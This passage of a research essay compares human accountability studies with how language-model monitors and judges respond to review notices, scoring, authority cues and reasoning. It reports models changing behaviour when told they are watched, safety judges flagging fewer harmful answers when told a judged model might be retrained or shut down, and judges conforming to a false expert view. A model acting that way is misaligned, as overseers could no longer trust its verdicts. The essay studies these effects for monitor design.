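The verdict-first judges were also more confident, at 69% compared with 56%. Liu suggests they used their reasons to convince themselves they had decided correctly. The experiment included only one case, in which the law favoured the injured man, so it can't separate sensitivity from threshold. Writing reasons first may have helped judges apply the law, or it may have made them stricter with everyone.

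In a related experiment, Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their decisions and reasoning in class, but these judges did not decide significantly differently from the others. This was a weak form of accountability, since the judges knew they would remain anonymous and would not have to answer questions.

A second set of experiments, in which 145 judges each decided two cases, comes closer to separating better judgment from a general shift. In the first case, three men robbed a woman, and she chased them in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or committed manslaughter. Half of them learned that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken, which a separate trial would deal with and which should not have affected this verdict. In the second case, a man had stolen from his co-workers, and half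 of the judges learned that he had a recent conviction for theft, which the law required them to consider.

Some judges decided immediately, some wrote their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before deciding. The table gives the average sentence in years for the first case and the number of years each additional fact added.

| Procedure | Bribe not mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Extra for the bribe | Extra for the earlier theft |
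|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate decision | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| Reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| One-minute wait | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The judges who wrote reasons first seem to have separated relevant facts from irrelevant ones better. The influence of the bribe shrank by about three quarters, while that of the earlier theft hardly changed. If writing reasons had only made the judges more lenient, both kinds of fact would probably have lost some of their effect. The evidence is not strong, because the groups had only about 24 judges each and the drop in the bribe's influence was only marginally significant. The one-minute wait worked about as well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from extra time to think.

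### When written reasons keep irrelevant facts out

Liu's judges gave an irrelevant fact less weight when they wrote their reasons first, but Tetlock and Boettger's students gave irrelevant details more weight when they expected to justify their predictions. This may be because the two groups differed in what counted as an acceptable reason. Judges know that the law does not let them lengthen a manslaughter sentence because the defendant took a bribe, and they would have trouble defending a sentence on that ground. Lawyers say such a decision "won't write". The students had no rule about which facts could affect a grade prediction, so they could turn almost any detail into a reason.

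A Swedish experiment gives this explanation only weak support. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, asked 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges whether a witness's conviction for weapons offences made his testimony about an assault less credible. Some had to give reasons for and against before they answered. Among professionals, 79% of those who gave reasons saw the conviction as irrelevant, compared with 76% of those who did not. Among lay judges, the shares were 61% and 63%. The researchers estimate an 87% probability that writing reasons reduced the weight professionals gave the conviction, which they call weak evidence. Most judges who wrote no reasons also ignored the conviction, so there was little bias to remove.

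Even a clear rule about relevance does not guarantee honest reasons. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave real judges an appeal and varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Liu notes that these judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges can use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased decision, so a judge who cannot justify a verdict on its real grounds may still be able to justify it on others.

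The kind of justification people have to write also matters. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, compared three types of memo that auditors can use to justify a judgment: supporting, balanced and component. In a case based on a real client that had experienced fraud, the type of memo could affect the outcome. Comparing only "justification" with "no justification" would not reveal such differences.

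Who writes the reasons also matters. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that delegating the writing to someone else, as many judges do when their clerks draft opinions, reinforced the judges' biases.

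## Which human findings carry over to language models

A person who has to justify a judgment expects that they might face consequences, such as a colleague asking awkward questions or a manager remembering a mistake. Thinking harder can prevent that embarrassment. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for better judgment all concern what people expect from their audience.

A monitor's run normally ends with its answer, and it starts the next case with no memory of the last. Telling it to justify its verdict can still change the verdict. The monitor may write more text before the verdict, and the verdict then depends on that text. The instruction may also bring out patterns learned from human writing, since people word an audit report differently from a private note. Or it may trigger habits that developers rewarded in training, such as long explanations or hedging.

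Human effects that come from working through a case could therefore carry over through the extra text. Effects that come from fear of blame could carry over only if human writing or training has left the model with a similar habit. If a is a notice that someone will review the verdict, a reasons-first monitor follows

P(v | x, a) = Σ_r P(r | x, a) × P(v | x, a, r)

The notice appears in both factors, so it can change the reasons, the verdict the monitor reaches from them, or both. An experimenter could separate these effects by deleting the notice after the monitor has written its reasons, or by adding it only at that point. No one seems to have published such a test on a monitor.

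### Telling a model that someone will check

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, mathematics problems with one of two instructions. The first told the model that someone would review its reasoning and that it should show its steps. The second asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. With the first instruction, the model wrote over 1,000 more characters of reasoning on average. In 24 runs, it got one fewer answer right at medium reasoning effort and two more right at high effort. Confident wrong answers fell from four to two at both levels.

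The model wrote more reasoning, as an accountable person might, but was not clearly more accurate. The notice may not have caused the extra length, since an instruction to show steps would probably have had that effect by itself. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that phrases about review often accompany long, cautious answers in training data, so the model adopts that style whether or not it helps.

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had groups of GPT-5.2 agents debate whether AI is conscious. The agents' vocabulary became more varied during every debate. The increase was 24.9% when they were told that university researchers were evaluating them, 22.2% when the evaluator was an AI auditor, and 17.7% when researchers were only a passive audience. Agents wrote their longest messages for the passive audience. The five conditions differed overall, but this doesn't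 show that human and AI evaluators had different effects. The experiment measured only style, because there is no agreed answer to whether AI is conscious.

The nearest test of accountability for a judgment comes from Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. A model had to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from. It saw one chip, and another participant reported the colour of a second. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model did not know this and had to estimate the participant's reliability. An estimate of 0.5 meant that the report was worthless. In some sessions, the prompt announced a score for each estimate:

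score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one.

Without scoring, GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort estimated 0.81 on average, close to the truth. When it was told about the score but never told whether the reports were true, it chose 0.5 in 97% to 100% of first rounds and stayed there for all twelve rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra also treated most reports as worthless. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved with scoring, dismissing 10% to 27% of participants instead of 50% to 90%. Claude Opus 5 did not change.

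The scoring rule makes 0.5 a safe choice, because it earns 0.75 whether the report is true or false. An estimate of 0.8 would have earned 0.84 on average, but only 0.36 if the report was false. Luna's choice resembles that of a person who picks the option easiest to defend, although the experiment does not show why Luna made it.

When the models also got feedback after each round on whether the report was true, they began to judge participants by their records. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between participants described as Black and those described as white was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations. The most accurate forecasters in Chang and colleagues' tournament also had both scoring and feedback, and a warning about being scored cannot replace feedback in either case.

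The urn experiment tests accountability for results. The models explained their estimates in every condition, so the experiment cannot show the effect of requiring an explanation. On thoroughness, researchers have found longer answers in models but have not shown that telling a model its work will be reviewed makes its verdicts more accurate.

### Early and late notice

In Tetlock's criminal case, notice that they would have to justify their verdict helped people only if they received it before reading the evidence. Most language models process text from left to right, so a notice can change how the model encodes a case only if it comes before the case. Early notice may therefore work better for models too. But a model can refer back to every word of the case when it writes its verdict, whereas Tetlock's participants had only their memories and first impressions, so the main reason late notice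 failed for people doesn't apply to models. Moving the same notice from the start of a monitor's prompt to the end would test whether timing still matters.

People who marked their position before writing down their thoughts wrote simpler, more one-sided ones only if they expected a discussion. A monitor that gives its verdict first can do something similar without an audience, because it generates its reasons from text that already includes the verdict. Promising anonymity might make a person's reasons more balanced, but there is less reason to expect that of a monitor. Having the monitor give its reasons first addresses the cause more directly.

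### Agreeing with the reviewer

Of the human findings, conformity has the clearest counterpart in language models, in the form of sycophancy and bandwagon bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports conformity even in judges that can check the facts themselves. In one example, two judges inspected the same database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One scored the work 0.99, while the other, which had seen a false assessment from a supposed expert, scored it 0.70 and failed it.

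Authority can affect a model's judgment even without a stated opinion. On factual questions, Marioriyad and colleagues labelled one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source. Swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 percentage points, compared with 7 when the labels were "human" and "unknown". Tone can matter too. *RAudit* (2026) gave the same critique either a polite or a stern introduction, and found that the stern version did the most harm to weaker models.

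These experiments do not distinguish between trying to please a reviewer and learning from one. An expert's opinion of a database transfer is normally good evidence, so a judge might give it too much weight without any tendency to please. In the 1989 discussion experiment, the partner's politics were not evidence about which policy was right. A comparable test would tell a monitor that its reviewer generally dislikes unnecessary flags, or generally worries about missed harm, without revealing the reviewer's opinion of the case. A search for this comparison found no published test of this kind on monitors, so conformity to a reviewer's known preferences is only plausible, whereas conformity to a stated view has been measured.

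The benefit of giving a monitor an audience with unknown views is also untested. The monitor could use its chain of thought to anticipate objections from several sides, as people did when they didn't know their audience's views, but explicitly telling it to argue both sides would be simpler.

Anticipating a particular reviewer's objections requires working out what the reviewer believes, and more reasoning does not reliably help models do this. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories about what one character thinks another character thinks. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting cut its accuracy from 83.8% to 69.3%. On a test based on conversations, with fewer layers of belief, reasoning effort made almost no difference.

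Part of the decline may come from the experiment's limit of 2,048 output tokens, which the researchers set wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would cut off English text. Some of these errors may therefore be unfinished answers rather than failures of reasoning.

### Changing the threshold

Models also become more or less willing to flag when a prompt mentions consequences. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to label chatbot answers safe or unsafe. Some answers were subtly harmful, such as one that described how bleach reacts with ammonia without warning against mixing them. Some prompts said that low scores would get the model that wrote the answers retrained or shut down, and others said that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

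On one of the two safety datasets, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 32.7% of subtly harmful answers with the retraining warning, down from 38.7% without it. Its false alarm rate on safe answers also fell, from 10.0% to 7.3%. By the standard signal detection formulas, sensitivity (d') stayed at about 1.0 while the threshold for flagging (c) rose from 0.78 to 0.95, so the change was almost entirely in the threshold.

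The effect was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In the detailed results for both safety datasets, the flag rate fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Thirteen of the rises were on the second dataset. On that dataset, the retraining warning did not change Qwen's flag rate for subtly harmful answers, which stayed at 41.3%.

The direction of the change also fits poorly with how people respond to the risk of blame. A person who might be held responsible for releasing a harmful model to millions of users has a reason to flag more. But the largest drop in the safety tests came with the prompt about such a release, where DeepSeek-R1-32B's flag rate for subtly harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1-32B's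 reasoning, although it could have missed a paraphrase. The prompts described consequences for the model being judged, so they do not test how a judge behaves when it is accountable for its own mistakes.

Praise can also shift the balance of errors. In another of Ahmed and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B made four confident errors when the prompt praised caution and eight when it praised confidence. A mild warning had a larger effect in the urn experiment. Telling Luna that the participant's reports "are not always accurate" raised the share of reports it treated as worthless from 34% to 72% for participants described as Black, and from 13% to 37% for those described as white.

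Automation bias did not carry over in the restaurant test by Chen and colleagues, where detailed accounts of an assistant's checks made some models more suspicious. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of sound recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most elaborate one. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described cut the 96% to 65%. In about half of all the false alarms that remained with those labels, the checker objected that no review confirmed some requirement. Because the evidence of every error was in plain view, the test does not show whether an elaborate account could hide an error that is harder to find.

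Researchers have measured threshold shifts in models many times. The human findings poorly predict the direction of these shifts, which depends on the model and the wording.

### Irrelevant details

Dilution could occur in a model because every detail in the prompt can influence the verdict. A chain of thought could also turn an irrelevant detail into a reason, as the students in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment did. But I found no published study that repeats their experiment with a language model, and none of the related studies varies whether the model expects to justify its prediction.

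The closest evidence comes from medical cases. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) tested whether models judged that a case contained enough information to reach an answer. When the models did not reason first, adding about eight tokens of irrelevant text made all five more likely to treat the case as undecidable. Reasoning greatly reduced the effect, but some remained in longer cases, including for Claude Opus 4.5.

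If this result applies to dilution, reasoning would protect models from irrelevant details, whereas accountability made students more vulnerable to them. However, the two experiments measured different things, since the students made predictions, which moved towards the average, while the models judged whether they could answer at all. A direct test would give a monitor strong evidence of harm, add details that people have rated as worthless, and compare its scores when it is and isn't asked for reasons.

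### Tasks on which thinking does harm

The most direct test of whether human findings predict model behaviour involves reasoning without an audience. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without chain of thought on versions of six kinds of task that people do worse on when they put their thoughts into words.

- **Letter strings:** The model sees 15 strings that follow a hidden pattern and decides whether a new one fits.
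- **Faces:** It sees a face and picks the same person from five similar-looking candidates.
- **Vehicles:** It learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback. One feature gives the right group 80% of the time, but only the licence plate identifies every vehicle.
- **Contradictions:** It decides whether two statements can both be true.
- **Tilted cups:** It estimates how much water a cup needs for the water to reach the rim at the same angle as in another cup.
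- **Apartments:** It chooses the best of four apartments from a long list of features.

The table gives results for two models that took all six tests. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the vehicles. Those figures are the average number of passes through the list before the model got every vehicle right, up to a limit of 15.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, reasoning | Claude 3 Opus, direct | Claude 3 Opus, reasoning |
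|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | 87.5 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Faces | 64.0 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Vehicles (passes) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Contradictions | 53.2 | 93.9 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Tilted cups | 38 | 40 | 42 | 38 |
| Apartments | 80 | 87 | 72 | 84 |

(The contradictions come from the largest of three datasets, and the apartments from the sets with the clearest winner.)

Chain of thought lowered accuracy on the first three tasks. The largest reported drop, 36.3 percentage points on the letter strings, is the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, because the researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. Part of that gap may therefore reflect other differences between the models. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points avoids this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception on this task, scoring 65.9% without reasoning and 67.7% with it.

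In the vehicle task, GPT-4o with chain of thought levelled off at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following a tempting rule that holds 80% of the time. When it answered directly, it learned the exceptions within two or three passes. A strong instruction to match licence plates restored its performance with chain of thought, so it could use the right method but did not do so without being told. A monitor that settles on a neat general rule while reasoning could similarly miss the exceptions in a company's policy.

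Liu and colleagues attribute the results on the other three tasks to differences between people and models. The people in the contradiction study had no training in logic, whereas models' training data includes a great deal of it. People can imagine tilting a cup, but models probably have no such physical intuition to disrupt. People had to remember the apartments' features, while models had the list in their context and could add up the advantages. These explanations are plausible, but they acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may itself have removed the harm.

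They also compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chain of thought. In 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, none had as large an average drop. Human failures therefore seem useful for finding model failures. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the comparison suggests, because the 50 results come from only six kinds of task and are not independent. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier.

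### Cues that add up and cues that interact

The 2011 experiments by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga suggest another way to predict when analysis will help. They compared tasks in which each cue adds a fixed amount to the answer with tasks in which the meaning of one cue depends on another. With two cues, x₁ and x₂, the difference is between

- adding up: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂
- reading together: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂

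Process accountability had the advantage only when the cues added up, probably because it encourages people to assess cues one at a time.

The apartment task fits this pattern, since the best apartment has the highest total and reasoning mostly helped models find it. The letter strings fit too, because whether a letter belongs depends on its neighbours. The fever syrup reply does not fit, because a chain of thought can find the error even though the figures have to be read together. For models, being able to state the rule that connects the cues may matter more than whether the cues interact. That would also explain the gains on contradictions, where the rule is a familiar one from logic. No one seems to have tested this by giving a model both kinds of task while changing only what it has to justify.

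Judgments about people are one case where such predictions are hard. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used 200 discussions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Models read a user's opinion and a reply, then predicted the belief, emotion and intent in the user's next message, choosing from four options. The table gives accuracy in percent for three Qwen3.5 models with thinking off and on.

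| Model | Belief, off | Belief, on | Emotion, off | Emotion, on | Intent, off | Intent, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.0 | 63.5 | 25.3 | 25.0 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| 35B | 71.8 | 69.8 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 73.8 | 66.5 |
| 397B | 80.5 | 79.0 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 75.0 | 74.5 |

Thinking helped the two larger models predict emotion but lowered accuracy on belief at all three sizes. Zamani and colleagues suggest that careful reading helps with emotion because the cues are subtle, while people state their beliefs more openly, so thinking only adds complications. In the face task, by contrast, putting a subtle impression into words hurt performance. The difference may be that the emotional cues were already in words.

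The drops on belief are only 6 to 10 of 400 questions, so each could be chance, although all three go in the same direction. The gains on emotion are larger, at 22 and 31 questions, but the answer key for emotion is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the key from the users' actual replies. When three people who could also see those replies chose answers for a sample of questions, their average agreement was 0.62 on emotion and 0.91 on belief, where 1 is perfect.
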